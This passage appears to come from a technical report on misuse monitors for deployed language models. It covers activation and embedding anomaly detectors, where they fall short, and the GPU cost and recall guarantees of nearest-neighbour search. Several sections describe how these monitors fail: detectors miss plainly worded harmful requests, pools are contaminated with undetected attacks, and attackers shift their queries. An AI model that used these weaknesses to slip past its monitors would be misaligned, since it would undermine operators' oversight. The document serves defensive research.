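Activations might reveal an anomaly that the text does not. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on sets of questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The anomaly to detect was the model following the faulty rule.

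The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with other names of both kinds, so a good detector had to accept unfamiliar Alice-like prompts and flag the Bob-like ones. LOF stored the activations of every training example in each layer, while Mahalanobis distance stored a mean and covariance for each layer. These are the average ROC-AUCs:

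| Model | LOF | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Storing every example brought little benefit. The two scores' results had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so running both would add almost no information.

Performance depended heavily on the task. Averaged over all the detectors in the study, ROC-AUC was 0.86 to 0.97 on arithmetic. On the five other subjects, detection on Llama was no better than guessing (0.42 to 0.53). Three of those failures mean little because Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, but detection also failed on city populations and text sentiment, where Llama had learned it. On Mistral, the detectors failed on sentiment (0.49) and science questions (0.52). Nearly all the easy science questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even the normal test questions looked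 unlike the stored ones.

Johnston and colleagues also found that detection was easier, often much easier, in an earlier version with only one name for each behaviour. They suspect those detectors had simply learned to recognise "Alice". A monitor can likewise score highly by detecting a surface feature that happens to separate two test sets.

### Tests on prompts and conversations

*Trust The Typical*, or T3 (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), screens prompts by how typical they are. It stores about 40,000 safe prompts, encoded with three small models. For each query and encoder, T3 computes four neighbour statistics, such as whether the query lies within the k-th neighbour distance of any stored prompt. It then measures how unusual the combination of these statistics is among safe prompts.

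To catch 95% of harmful texts, one version of T3 had to flag between 2% and 19% of safe prompts on six toxicity and hate-speech datasets. Nine older anomaly detectors running on embeddings mostly had to flag more than 90%. On six sets of attacks and other harmful requests, T3's false-positive rate ranged from 17% to 88%. Its best false-positive rate, 2%, would produce 52 million false alarms a day in the running example.

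Even these figures may overstate T3's accuracy. The harmful texts came from different datasets than the safe ones, so T3 could have benefited from differences in style. Two of its four statistics also compare each query with the other queries under test, and without them the false-positive rate on four test sets rose from under 2% to between 21% and 35%. Those two statistics would probably help less in live traffic, because the tests contained many harmful texts at once, while nearly all of a real misuse query's neighbours would be harmless. A fairer test used OR-Bench, where the safe and toxic prompts come from one collection and the safe ones look risky. T3 flagged 22% to 25% of those safe prompts.

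On activations, a probe trained with labelled examples is still clearly better than detectors fitted only to safe prompts. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on six models. Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to safe prompts, had ROC-AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91, while a linear probe trained on safe and unsafe prompts had 0.97 to 0.99. Their own method, also fitted only to safe prompts, converts each activation into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and groups the safe prompts into clusters. It then measures a prompt's distance to the nearest cluster's centre using only the most frequently active features. Two versions scored between 0.76 and 0.94, without searching a pool.

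*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports an F1 score of 96.1% for Mahalanobis distance on about 2,000 prompts, over half of them jailbreaks. Its threshold was the 99th percentile of that distance, presumably on normal prompts. That implies a false-positive rate of about 1%, which is far too high for the running example.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

The main objection to anomaly detection is that it measures how unusual a query is, not whether it is harmful. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on the k-th neighbour distance can match an ideal classifier, but they assume that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of normal data. In chatbot traffic, many queries outside the dense regions are harmless, and some misuse falls within them.

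New products are one source of harmless anomalies. Suppose a customer launches an application that accounts for 1% of the running example's traffic and uses a format missing from the pool. It would send 26 million unusual queries a day, about a thousand for every misuse query. Ronchetti found that the last token's activation shifts as a text gets longer, so long documents also cause harmless anomalies.

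Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combined a guard model with Mahalanobis distance on its activations and tested it on harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations, while the combination flagged 98.4% of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. T3's language tests can't show whether T3 also flags harmless text in rare languages, because all the prompts they counted as anomalies were harmful.

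Detectors that look for unusual queries can miss misuse that looks ordinary. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that applies a simplified Mahalanobis distance to the changes between layers. On Qwen 2.5 models, it caught 84.5% to 99% of jailbreaks that contain a machine-optimised string of odd text. For harmful requests without any jailbreak wording, it caught 27% on Llama 3, 61% on Gemma 2, and 65% and 92% on a smaller and a larger Qwen model. The detector therefore responds partly to strange wording, so it can miss someone who simply asks for help with an attack. The higher rate on the larger Qwen model suggests that frontier models' activations might separate plain harmful requests better, but two models are weak evidence.

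In a counterexample from Ganguly and colleagues, T3 caught 95% of attacks that disguise a harmful request as a student's question, while flagging 4.4% of safe prompts. That is a good result for disguised requests, but the attacks share a recognisable style, so a stricter test would include harmless student questions in that style.

### Choosing what to review

Defenders of anomaly detection reply that an alarm doesn't have to block a conversation. Feng and colleagues suggest sending flagged conversations to the developer for review and adding the harmless ones to the detector's training data. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations, the share of Swahili conversations the monitor flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it still caught as many harmful conversations.

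A weak signal is better used to choose which queries to review. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 queries a day. In a random sample of the running example's traffic, the reviewer would find one misuse query every 100 days. If an anomaly detector catches 50% of misuse with a 1% false-positive rate, misuse is about 50 times as common among the queries it flags, and the reviewer would find one every two days by reading those instead.

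Clustering the flagged queries by similarity can improve the yield further. The new application's 26 million queries would form one or a few large groups, and a reviewer could judge each group from a handful of examples. Harmless groups then go into the pool of normal use, and harmful ones go into the misuse pool as examples for matching. *AdaptiveGuard* automates part of this process by using flagged prompts to update its guard model. However, an attack sent only once may never form a group, and the deployed model will usually have answered before anyone reviews the query.

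Anomaly scores can also support a classifier, but they add less when false alarms must be rare. Feng and colleagues tested a guard model on seven kinds of failure missing from its training data. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average detection rate from 38.8% to 44.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The gain was 12 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 2%, but only about one point at 0.5%. The combination caught fewer than 3% of the conversations with insecure code, all of which the guard model alone had missed.

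### The size and purity of the pool

A misuse pool can be small because it only has to cover the misuse that the operator wants to match. A pool of normal use has to cover everything harmless that people ask, since each gap causes false alarms. With k = 10, a kind of use counts as normal once the pool holds about ten close examples of it. A random sample of traffic would contain these numbers on average:

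| Share of traffic | Queries a day | Examples in small pool | Examples in large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 259,200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2,592 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 26 | 0.01 | 1 |

A kind of harmless use that makes up a millionth of traffic would add only 2,592 false alarms a day, but there may be thousands of such kinds. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.001%, all the harmless uses missing from the pool must together make up no more than one query in 100,000. The table's estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because a good encoder can place a new kind of request close to related ones.

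Benchmarks provide little evidence that a small pool of safe prompts is sufficient for rare uses. T3 had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 with 1,000 safe prompts, but those prompts came from a few public datasets, and it was tested at false-positive rates of several percent.

Larger pools also contain more undetected misuse. A random sample of live traffic would put about 1,000 misuse queries in the large pool, compared with 10 in the small one. If the 1,000 consisted of 20 examples of each of 50 kinds of attack, a new query of any of those kinds would have enough neighbours to pass as normal with k = 10. In the small pool, most would have too few.

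Raising k to 1,000 in the large pool would restore the alarms, but it would also flag any harmless use with fewer than 1,000 stored examples. The ratio k/N roughly sets how common a use must be to count as normal, whether or not it is harmful. Sun and colleagues kept this ratio fixed in their ImageNet tests, lowering k from 1,000 to 10 when they cut the pool to 1% of its size.

Mahalanobis distance is also vulnerable to undetected attacks in the traffic it treats as normal, although it stores no individual queries. If 20 conversations can make Swahili look normal, 20 undetected attacks of one kind might do the same for that attack. In an extreme case, Ganguly and colleagues stored chatbot replies that people had preferred as safe and tested whether various methods could detect the replies people had rejected. No method did significantly better than guessing. The supposedly safe replies contained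 a good deal of toxic text and were often nearly identical to the rejected ones.

An operator can run existing classifiers over the pool and delete what they flag. This removes familiar misuse but leaves the attacks the classifiers miss, which anomaly detection is supposed to find. A pool collected before an attack existed can't contain it, but it also has no examples of harmless uses that appeared later.

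## Estimating the cost of exact search

Exact search compares a query with every vector in the pool, so it misses no neighbours and the compute it needs is easy to estimate in advance. Some search structures are designed to skip part of the pool and still find every neighbour, but Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, point out that classical ones must examine most of the data when vectors have many dimensions. In the running example, one exact lookup per query takes little compute compared with running the model, but one lookup per token can take more than the model itself.

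### Arithmetic and memory for one lookup

Comparing a query with one stored vector of d numbers takes d multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 2d operations. At 16 bits, each number occupies two bytes. For a pool of N vectors:

operations per lookup = 2 × N × d

bytes read per lookup = 2 × N × d

A lookup in the small pool therefore takes 8.2 billion operations and reads 8.2 GB. A lookup in the large pool takes 819 billion operations and reads 819 GB.

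It helps to compare a lookup with the computation the deployed model does for each token. A language model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any one token. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, worked with Beam, a model that has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Beam uses about 46 billion operations per token, so a lookup in the small pool takes as much computation as processing 0.18 of a token, and a lookup in the large pool takes as much as processing 18 tokens.

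For a query of 1,000 tokens, exact search adds this much to the arithmetic the model needs to read the query:

| Lookups | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| One per query | 0.018% | 1.8% |
| One per token | 18% | 1,780% |

With one lookup per query, search adds a smaller percentage as queries get longer. At 18,000 tokens, the large pool adds only 0.1%. With one lookup per token, the percentage stays the same at any query length. Beam's activation vectors, which have 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096, would raise every figure in the table by a quarter.

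Researchers have had to keep their pools small when each part of an input needs a separate lookup. In driving-scene tests by Galesso and colleagues, accuracy was still rising with a million stored vectors, but the computation needed to search them for every image region made that size unattractive. A text monitor could reduce the number of lookups by searching only for every 256th token, as Ronchetti did. A 1,000-token query would then need about four lookups.

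### Memory bandwidth and batching

Operation counts understate how long a single lookup takes, because a processor can do arithmetic much faster than it can read memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the specifications of a current GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. The GPU has 268 GB of usable memory, reads 8 TB a second and performs up to 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For one lookup in the small pool, reading the vectors takes 1.02 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes less than 0.004 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

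Batching queries uses arithmetic capacity that a single query leaves idle. The GPU reads each stored vector once and compares it with every query in the batch. A batch of B queries needs B times the arithmetic of one query but almost no extra reading, so the GPU performs about B operations for every byte it reads. The B300 can perform 2,250 trillion operations and read 8 trillion bytes per second, or about 281 operations per byte. A batch of up to about 281 queries therefore takes roughly as long as a single query. For larger batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck and the time grows with the size of the batch.

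Sharma (2026), in *TileMaxSim*, puts the break-even point for the older H100 GPU at 295 operations per byte. This calculation is easy to get wrong because manufacturers often advertise a peak speed that applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. For the H100, that speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice what an ordinary vector search can use. The B300 figure above does not assume these zeros. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for its next generation are 4,000 trillion operations and 22 TB a second, which would lower the break-even point to about 180 queries.

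Batching greatly reduces the time per query in practice. Dazzi, Guglielmo and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Nearest-Neighbor Search on Energy-Efficient FPGA Devices*, searched 8.8 million text vectors of 769 numbers each on an A100, a GPU from 2020. A single query took 93.7 milliseconds. In a batch of 6,980, the time per query fell to 0.806 milliseconds, a 116-fold reduction.

Even so, the batch ran at only about 17 trillion operations a second, around 5% of what the A100 can reach with 16-bit numbers. The index took up 28 GB of memory, which implies that the software stored 32-bit numbers. That probably explains much of the gap. An operator who simply installs a standard search library may therefore need many times more hardware than they would estimate from the peak figures.

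After computing the similarities, the GPU must also select the nearest vectors. *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) shows that selection can become the bottleneck, because it uses slower general-purpose instructions instead of the fast matrix units. With vectors of 128 numbers, an A100 can run only 16 such instructions per comparison before selection slows the search. This limit grows in proportion to vector length, so it is 512 instructions for the 4,096 numbers in the running example. Selection is especially easy for misuse matching with k = 1, since the GPU only has to store the highest similarity so far.

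A large service that receives 30,000 queries a second can fill a batch of 281 in 9.4 milliseconds. A small service may have to search for each query separately, but one B300 can still do about 980 of these single-query lookups a second in the small pool.

### How many GPUs, and at what price

With large batches, the number of GPUs depends on arithmetic:

GPUs = lookups per second × 2Nd / (peak operations per second × share of peak reached)

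The share of peak arithmetic that a GPU achieves is the hardest term to estimate. Sharma timed three programs for a closely related task, which compares sets of vectors and keeps the highest similarity. With large enough inputs, one program exceeded 40% of the H100's peak. If a B300 also reached 40%, it would perform 900 trillion operations a second. The running example needs 246 trillion operations a second for the small pool and 24,600 trillion for the large one, or 0.27 and 27 GPUs respectively.

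A real service needs spare capacity for busy hours and breakdowns, so the estimates below double the number of GPUs. The small pool then needs two, the minimum that includes a spare. The large pool needs 55, or 56 if the operator rents whole eight-GPU machines. NVIDIA's DGX B300, one such machine, has 2.1 TB of GPU memory, enough to hold two copies of the large pool.

Prices vary more than the hardware estimates for the small pool do. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists a median B300 price for November 2026 of $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 if reserved in advance, but only 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available. SemiAnalysis's cost model gives $2.26 to $3.00 an hour, depending on the type of provider. For the B200, a similar GPU with less memory, SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $3.68 an hour for April 2026, while Sarı's November median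 is $7.99.

At $5.02 an hour, with queries of 1,000 tokens, the running example costs:

| Design | GPUs at 40% of peak | GPUs rented | Cost per hour | Cost per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool, one lookup per query | 0.27 | 2 | $10 | $0.09 |
| Large pool, one lookup per query | 27 | 56 | $281 | $2.60 |
| Small pool, one lookup per token | 273 | 546 | $2,740 | $25 |
| Large pool, one lookup per token | 27,300 | 54,600 | $274,000 | $2,540 |

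With one lookup per query, the small pool costs about $88,000 a year and the large pool about $2.5 million. Depending on the B300 price, the large pool could cost from $1.1 million to $4.6 million a year. On the same assumptions, a model like Beam would need about 3,070 GPUs to read the queries, at $143 per million, before generating any answers.

These estimates depend on batching. If the GPUs handled each lookup separately, limited memory bandwidth would raise the requirement to 31 GPUs for the small pool and 3,072 for the large one, even with no spare capacity.

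A production system at LinkedIn shows that scanning a whole collection is practical, but also that 40% of peak may be optimistic. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for hundreds of millions of member profiles. Its first stage compares each query with every profile, using compressed vectors. The test setup split the profiles into 13 parts and kept four copies of each, with one copy per H200 GPU. With 35 million profiles per part, each GPU handled more than 500 queries, or about 17.5 billion comparisons, per second.

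The large pool in the running example needs 3 trillion comparisons a second. At LinkedIn's rate that would take about 170 GPUs, six times the estimate of 27, even though LinkedIn's first stage used vectors of only 256 numbers. But LinkedIn's GPUs also filtered profiles by attributes, selected 8,000 candidates, fetched fuller versions of those from the host computer's memory and scored them again. A monitor that needs one nearest neighbour can skip most of this. An operator should still time the actual search software on a few GPUs before ordering dozens.

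### Costs outside the search

A monitor that uses embeddings must first run an encoder, which can cost far more than the search. An encoder with half a billion parameters needs about a trillion operations for a 1,000-token query, which is 120 times as many as searching the small pool and slightly more than searching the large pool. With the same price and spare capacity as above, this encoder would need 67 GPUs and cost $3.10 per million queries. An encoder with 4 billion parameters, the size of LinkedIn's, would need about 530 GPUs and cost $25 per million queries of the same length.

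Embeddings are often shorter than activations, which offsets a little of the compute the encoder adds. BGE-M3's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, for example, so lookups take a quarter as much compute as they do with activations. But for most pools, the encoder will still account for most of the total.

Using activations removes the need to run an encoder, but the activations have to be sent to the GPUs that run the search. At 30,000 queries a second, sending one 8,192-byte vector per query takes about 246 MB a second. A B300's network connection carries up to 100 GB a second, so this load is negligible even if the operator spreads the pool over many GPUs and sends every query to all of them. Sending a vector for every token, at 1,000 tokens per query, raises the total to 246 GB a second. No single B300 could receive that much, but hundreds of GPUs could share the traffic if each held a full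 copy of the pool. Storing the vectors for later analysis would take 21 TB a day at one per query, or 21 petabytes a day at one per token.

The operator could avoid the transfer by storing the small pool on the GPUs that run the model, where a copy would take up 3% of a B300's memory. But batches would be small, because each group of GPUs receives only a fraction of the traffic. Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four B300s. If about 770 such groups shared the running example's traffic, each would receive about 39 queries a second and would have to search for most of them separately. The lookups would use as much GPU time as 31 B300s running continuously, about 1% of the fleet. That is far more than two dedicated GPUs, though some operators may accept it for a simpler system. The large pool would not fit, because a copy would fill three-quarters of a group's memory and leave too little room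 for the model.

Delay matters only if the service withholds its answer until the monitor has finished. With the large pool spread across 56 GPUs, collecting a batch of 300 queries takes up to 10 milliseconds and searching takes another 5, plus network time. Beam's median time to first token was 288 milliseconds without monitoring. If the monitor reads activations from a middle layer, the search can begin before the model finishes processing the query, so monitoring may add no delay at all.

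Queues and scheduling can make the actual delay much longer than the calculated search time. When Alfano and colleagues ran a probe with only 350,000 parameters on one of the GPUs serving Beam, the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds with 64 simultaneous users. At LinkedIn, the slowest 5% of searches took at least 73 milliseconds when the system re-scored 2,000 candidates, and at least 159 milliseconds when it re-scored 20,000. Both tests measured the whole serving system, so they are better guides to the delay users would notice than a calculation of search time alone.

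Serving several regions also raises the cost, because each needs its own copy of the pool and its own spare capacity. With traffic split evenly across five regions, the small pool needs ten GPUs instead of two, and its cost rises to $0.46 per million queries. The large pool needs 11 GPUs in each region, which means two eight-GPU machines per region, or 80 GPUs in total, at $3.72 per million queries. An operator could instead send all lookups to one region, but this would add network delay and might move user data across borders.

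### When exact search is enough

The running example can be generalised into a quick test. For L lookups per query, a model with A active parameters and T tokens per query:

search as a share of the model's arithmetic = (L × N × d) / (A × T)

Suppose the operator is willing to add 1% to the model's arithmetic. With Beam's 23 billion active parameters, 1,000-token queries and vectors of 4,096 numbers, exact search can then cover up to 56 million stored vectors at one lookup per query, or 56,000 at one lookup per token. An operator with a tight budget might prefer 0.1%, which lowers both limits tenfold.

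The formula assumes enough traffic to fill batches and keep the GPUs busy. For a smaller service, keeping the pool in memory sets a minimum cost. One copy of the large pool occupies at least four B300s, which cost $176,000 a year at the reserved price even if they screen only ten queries a second. Storing the vectors with fewer bits would reduce that minimum.

Approximate search can save at most the annual cost of exact search. For the small pool, that is $88,000 a year, and part of it would go on building the index, tuning it and checking what it misses, so exact search is the better choice. For the large pool, the maximum saving is $2.5 million a year, so an approximate index is worth testing, although a service that already spends $143 per million queries on reading prompts can afford another $2.60 to avoid search errors.

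Per-token lookups need approximation at much smaller pool sizes. Exact search is still affordable for pools as small as those of the published misuse matchers, but with a million vectors it would cost $24 million a year, and an operator would have to look up fewer tokens, shrink the pool or accept approximate results.

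## Choosing an approximate search method and reading its guarantee

Approximate search examines only part of the pool, so it can skip the one stored vector that should have raised an alarm. The common indexes use hash tables, partitions or neighbour graphs to pick which vectors to examine. For a monitor, what has been proved about the skipped vectors matters as much as how the index picks the others. This section mainly covers the large pool of 100 million vectors, because exact search on the small pool already takes little compute at one lookup per query.

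### Locality-sensitive hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) sorts vectors into buckets so that close vectors often share one. For cosine similarity, the operator draws a random direction and records as one bit whether each vector points along it or against it. Two vectors at an angle θ, in radians, get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π. One bit separates vectors only coarsely, so the index joins several bits into a bucket label and builds many tables, each with its own random directions. A search computes the query's label in every table, collects the vectors in the matching buckets and computes their exact distances to the query.

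Suppose the misuse threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.9, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. A stored vector at that angle to the query matches each bit of the query's label with probability 0.856 and a full 20-bit label with probability 0.045. With 100 tables, it has a 99% chance of sharing at least one bucket with the query. A vector at right angles to the query has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given label. If all 100 million stored vectors were at right angles to the query, the search would examine about 9,500 of them.

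Real embeddings are closer together. If every stored vector had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query, the same tables would return about 3 million candidates, counting repeats. Longer labels put fewer vectors in each bucket, but they also separate more of the close vectors, so the index needs more tables to reach the same search recall. Each table stores a four-byte identifier for every vector, so 100 tables add 40 GB to the 819 GB of vectors.

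Theorists state what LSH achieves as a (c, r) guarantee. If the pool contains a vector within distance r of the query, the search returns a vector within distance c × r, with at least some fixed probability. For a pool of N vectors:

query time ≈ N^ρ, memory for the tables ≈ N^(1+ρ), where ρ = ln(1/p₁) / ln(1/p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability that two vectors at distance r get the same hash value, and p₂ is the same probability at distance c × r. For Euclidean distance, the best hash functions chosen without looking at the data have ρ close to 1/c². For the large pool, N^ρ is 100 when c = 2 and about 4 million when c = 1.1, leaving out constant factors. The guaranteed saving is therefore large only if the operator accepts a loose ratio.

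A loose ratio is dangerous for a monitor because the search can miss the nearest vector. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, and twice that distance corresponds to a similarity of 0.6. With c = 2, the index can therefore return a vector with similarity 0.6 even when it holds a near copy of the attack with similarity 0.9, and the monitor raises no alarm because 0.6 is below its threshold. The operator could lower the threshold to 0.6, but the monitor would then flag every harmless query with a similarity above 0.6 to some stored attack.

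A tight ratio also does little to limit which vector the index returns. On SSNPP, a collection for detecting copied images, Loh and Lee found that for 92% of queries, the 100 nearest vectors all lay within 1.1 times the distance of the nearest one. For those queries, an index with c = 1.1 could return any of the 100. That hardly matters if the monitor uses only the distance, but it does matter if the monitor uses the neighbour's label or counts votes.

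The guarantee includes the ratio because the textbook algorithm stops after examining a limited number of candidates. An operator who examines every vector in the matching buckets keeps the 99% chance of finding the close vector itself, but the search time then depends on how many vectors those buckets hold.

### Partition indexes

A partition index, usually called IVF (for "inverted file"), divides the pool into partitions. A clustering algorithm such as k-means chooses representative points, called centroids, and the index assigns each vector to the partition of its nearest centroid. A search compares the query with all the centroids, picks the closest few partitions and computes exact distances to the vectors inside them. Raising nprobe, the number of partitions searched, increases search recall but makes the search slower.

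The typical error happens at the border between two partitions. A query can lie just inside one partition while its nearest stored vector lies just inside the other. If the search doesn't visit the second partition, it misses that vector and can't detect the error.

IVF needs little extra memory. At Loh and Lee's ratio of one partition per 1,000 vectors, the large pool has 100,000 centroids, which take up 0.8 GB. In their measurements, a plain IVF index added only 9 to 12 bytes per vector.

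With nprobe at 128, a search in the large pool makes 228,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. If GPUs again reach 40% of their peak speed, the arithmetic for 30,000 queries a second would need 0.06 of a B300 instead of 27 B300s.

Memory bandwidth cuts that saving from four-hundredfold to about sevenfold. Exact search reads each vector once and compares it with hundreds of queries, but IVF queries go to different partitions. In 10 milliseconds, 300 queries make 38,400 visits spread over 100,000 partitions, so they seldom share a read, and each query has to read about 1 GB of vectors on its own. The total is 31 TB a second, which would take four B300s running at full memory bandwidth. With eight, to leave spare capacity, IVF would cost about $350,000 a year instead of $2.5 million.

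The software implementation can erase any remaining speed advantage of IVF over exhaustive search. Loh and Lee ran FAISS, a widely used search library, on a 32-core processor. When they set nprobe high enough to answer every test query exactly, IVF generally processed batches more slowly than exhaustive search because it scanned the partitions separately for each query.

### Neighbour graphs

A neighbour graph links each stored vector to a few dozen others, most of them close by. HNSW and DiskANN are the best-known designs. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ANNLib*, describe the beam search that such graphs use:

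1. Start from an entry point and keep a list of the L closest vectors found so far.
2. Take the closest vector on the list whose links the search has not yet followed.
3. Compute the query's distance to every vector it links to, add those vectors to the list and cut the list back to the L closest.
4. Repeat until the search has followed the links of everything on the list.

Increasing the list length L, called efSearch in HNSW, improves search recall but slows the search. With a short list, the search can get stuck in a cluster that looks close while the true nearest vector lies in another. HNSW has upper layers with few vectors, which let the search cover long distances before it descends to the full graph. DiskANN keeps the full vectors on solid-state drives and only compressed copies in memory.

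The links have to lead somewhere useful without taking up too much space. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neighborhood Graph-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Revisited*, describe a pruning rule that HNSW and DiskANN share in slightly different forms. To link a vector p, the index first selects its closest candidate p*. It then drops any other candidate p′ for which

distance(p, p′) ≥ α × distance(p*, p′)

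because a search can reach p′ through p*. It repeats this with the candidates that remain. A larger α, usually between 1 and 2, keeps more links. A separate limit R caps the number per vector, and operators usually choose it by building and testing several complete indexes. Ma and colleagues derived a formula for R that cut construction time by a factor of 5.9 on average.

HNSW often allows 64 links per vector in the bottom layer. At four bytes each, these links add 256 bytes per vector, or 26 GB for the large pool, which is 3% of the vectors' own size. Loh and Lee measured an HNSW-based index that used 281 bytes per vector beyond the vectors themselves.

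Graph search is fast because it examines only a tiny part of the pool. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps grows only with the logarithm of N under their random model of how the index prunes links. But their bound allows each vector about N^(2/3) links, or roughly 215,000 in the large pool, ignoring constant factors, whereas practical indexes limit each vector to a few dozen.

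The worst case is much less encouraging. In *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (2023), Indyk and Xu built datasets on which HNSW, a related graph called NSG, and DiskANN as people normally run it all need time proportional to the size of the pool. On one of them, DiskANN examines at least 10% of the vectors before it finds any of the query's five nearest neighbours, which would be at least 10 million vectors in a pool of 100 million.

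Indyk and Xu also proved a positive result for a slower way of building DiskANN, which considers every other vector when it chooses each vector's links. If the data have low intrinsic dimension (they vary in only a few independent ways), the search quickly finds a vector within about (α + 1)/(α − 1) times the nearest distance. This ratio is 3 for α = 2 and 11 for α = 1.2, the value Loh and Lee used for DiskANN. If the nearest vector is a stored attack at distance 0.45, a ratio of 11 allows the index to return any vector within about 4.95. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so that includes everything in the pool.

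These datasets are artificial, and nobody has shown that a pool of prompts behaves like them. Still, they show that good benchmark results don't prove a method will perform well on every query.

### Levels of guarantee

An advertised "99%" can mean four quite different things. Loh and Lee classify them by what the probability refers to.

| Guarantee | What it promises | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned average | Search recall averaged 99% on the queries used for tuning | HNSW, DiskANN, IVF |
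| Average over a query distribution | New queries from the same distribution will average 99% | ConANN, CTR |
| Each query | Any given query reaches its target with at least 99% probability over the index's own random choices | PQR-Search |
| Certainty | Every query gets its true nearest vectors | Exact search |

The operator measures average recall on a set of queries with known answers, raises nprobe or L until the average reaches the target, and then uses that setting for all queries. This doesn't guarantee the same recall on later queries. Even when those queries resemble the ones used for tuning and the average still meets the target, many individual queries can fall below it.

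ConANN and CTR turn the measurement into a guarantee using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a safety margin from calibration queries. ConANN uses the margin to decide how many partitions to visit for each query. CTR runs HNSW first and sends doubtful results to a slower exact search. Both bounds hold on average if new queries come from the same distribution as the calibration queries. Some versions also limit the risk that the calibration queries were an unlucky sample.

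A guarantee on recall averaged over all traffic gives a misuse monitor almost no protection. In the running example, an average search recall of 99% would allow the index to miss every neighbour of 1% of queries, or 26 million a day. Only 26,000 queries a day are misuse, so the index could fail on all of them and lower the average by just 0.001 percentage points. Calibrating on misuse queries alone would prevent other traffic from masking these failures, but the guarantee would then cover only attacks that resemble the calibration set. It requires the query distribution to stay the same, which is the condition attackers are most likely to break because they can change their queries.

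A per-query guarantee avoids this condition. It treats the query and the pool as fixed and takes the probability over random choices made while building the index, so an unusual query has the same protection as a common one. For misuse matching with k = 1, the guarantee is easy to interpret because the search either finds the nearest stored attack or doesn't. With a guaranteed failure probability of at most 1%, the search would miss the nearest match for an average of at most about 259 of the day's 25,920 misuse queries.

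### How PQR-Search works

Each step of PQR-Search, which Loh and Lee introduced in November 2026, contributes to a per-query guarantee. The method first divides the pool into partitions, as IVF does, and computes the difference between each vector and its partition's centroid. It then applies one random rotation to these differences and stores only the sign of each coordinate, as one bit. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the resulting code takes 512 bytes, compared with 8,192 for the original vector, which the index also keeps.

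To answer a query, PQR-Search computes exact distances to all the vectors in the two closest partitions. The k-th smallest of these distances becomes the search radius r, since any vector further away can't be among the k nearest. IVF would stop here, but PQR-Search also checks the rest of the pool, using the codes to discard vectors that are almost certainly outside the radius.

Let x be a stored vector's distance from its centroid, y the query's distance from the same centroid, and s the cosine similarity between their directions as seen from there. Then

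distance² = x² + y² − 2xys

so the stored vector lies within r exactly when

s ≥ (x² + y² − r²) / (2xy)

The values x and y are known. If they differ by more than r, the vector is certainly out of range and the index skips the vector's code. Otherwise, the index estimates s from the code and discards the vector only if the estimate plus a safety margin is still below the required value.

The random rotation makes it possible to calculate the margin. It spreads the dataset's differences over all coordinates, so the error of the estimate follows a known distribution that doesn't depend on the data. Without the rotation, the differences could be concentrated in a few coordinates, which would make the signs misleading. The first test reads only 128 bits of each code, and for long vectors the standard deviation of its error is at most about 0.11.

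If a stored vector and a query both lie at distance 1 from the centroid and r = 0.7, the required similarity is (1 + 1 − 0.49)/2 = 0.755. For a 1% failure probability and k = 1, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.26, so the index discards vectors whose estimate is below about 0.50. A vector within the radius gets an estimate that low less than 1% of the time. An unrelated vector with a true similarity of 0.1 passes only if its estimate is too high by 0.4, which happens about once in 8,000 cases.

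If a vector passes, PQR-Search tests it again with a longer code. It then re-ranks the vectors that remain by their exact distances, and each closer vector it finds shrinks the radius for later tests. In Loh and Lee's experiments, a median of 0.17% of vectors needed an exact distance.

For larger k, the index only has to divide the permitted failure probability among the k true neighbours, not all N vectors, because wrongly discarding any other vector does no harm. A weaker guarantee also allows a narrower margin. An expected search recall of 90% for each query requires a margin of only 1.65 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 if each query must reach 90% recall with 99% probability.

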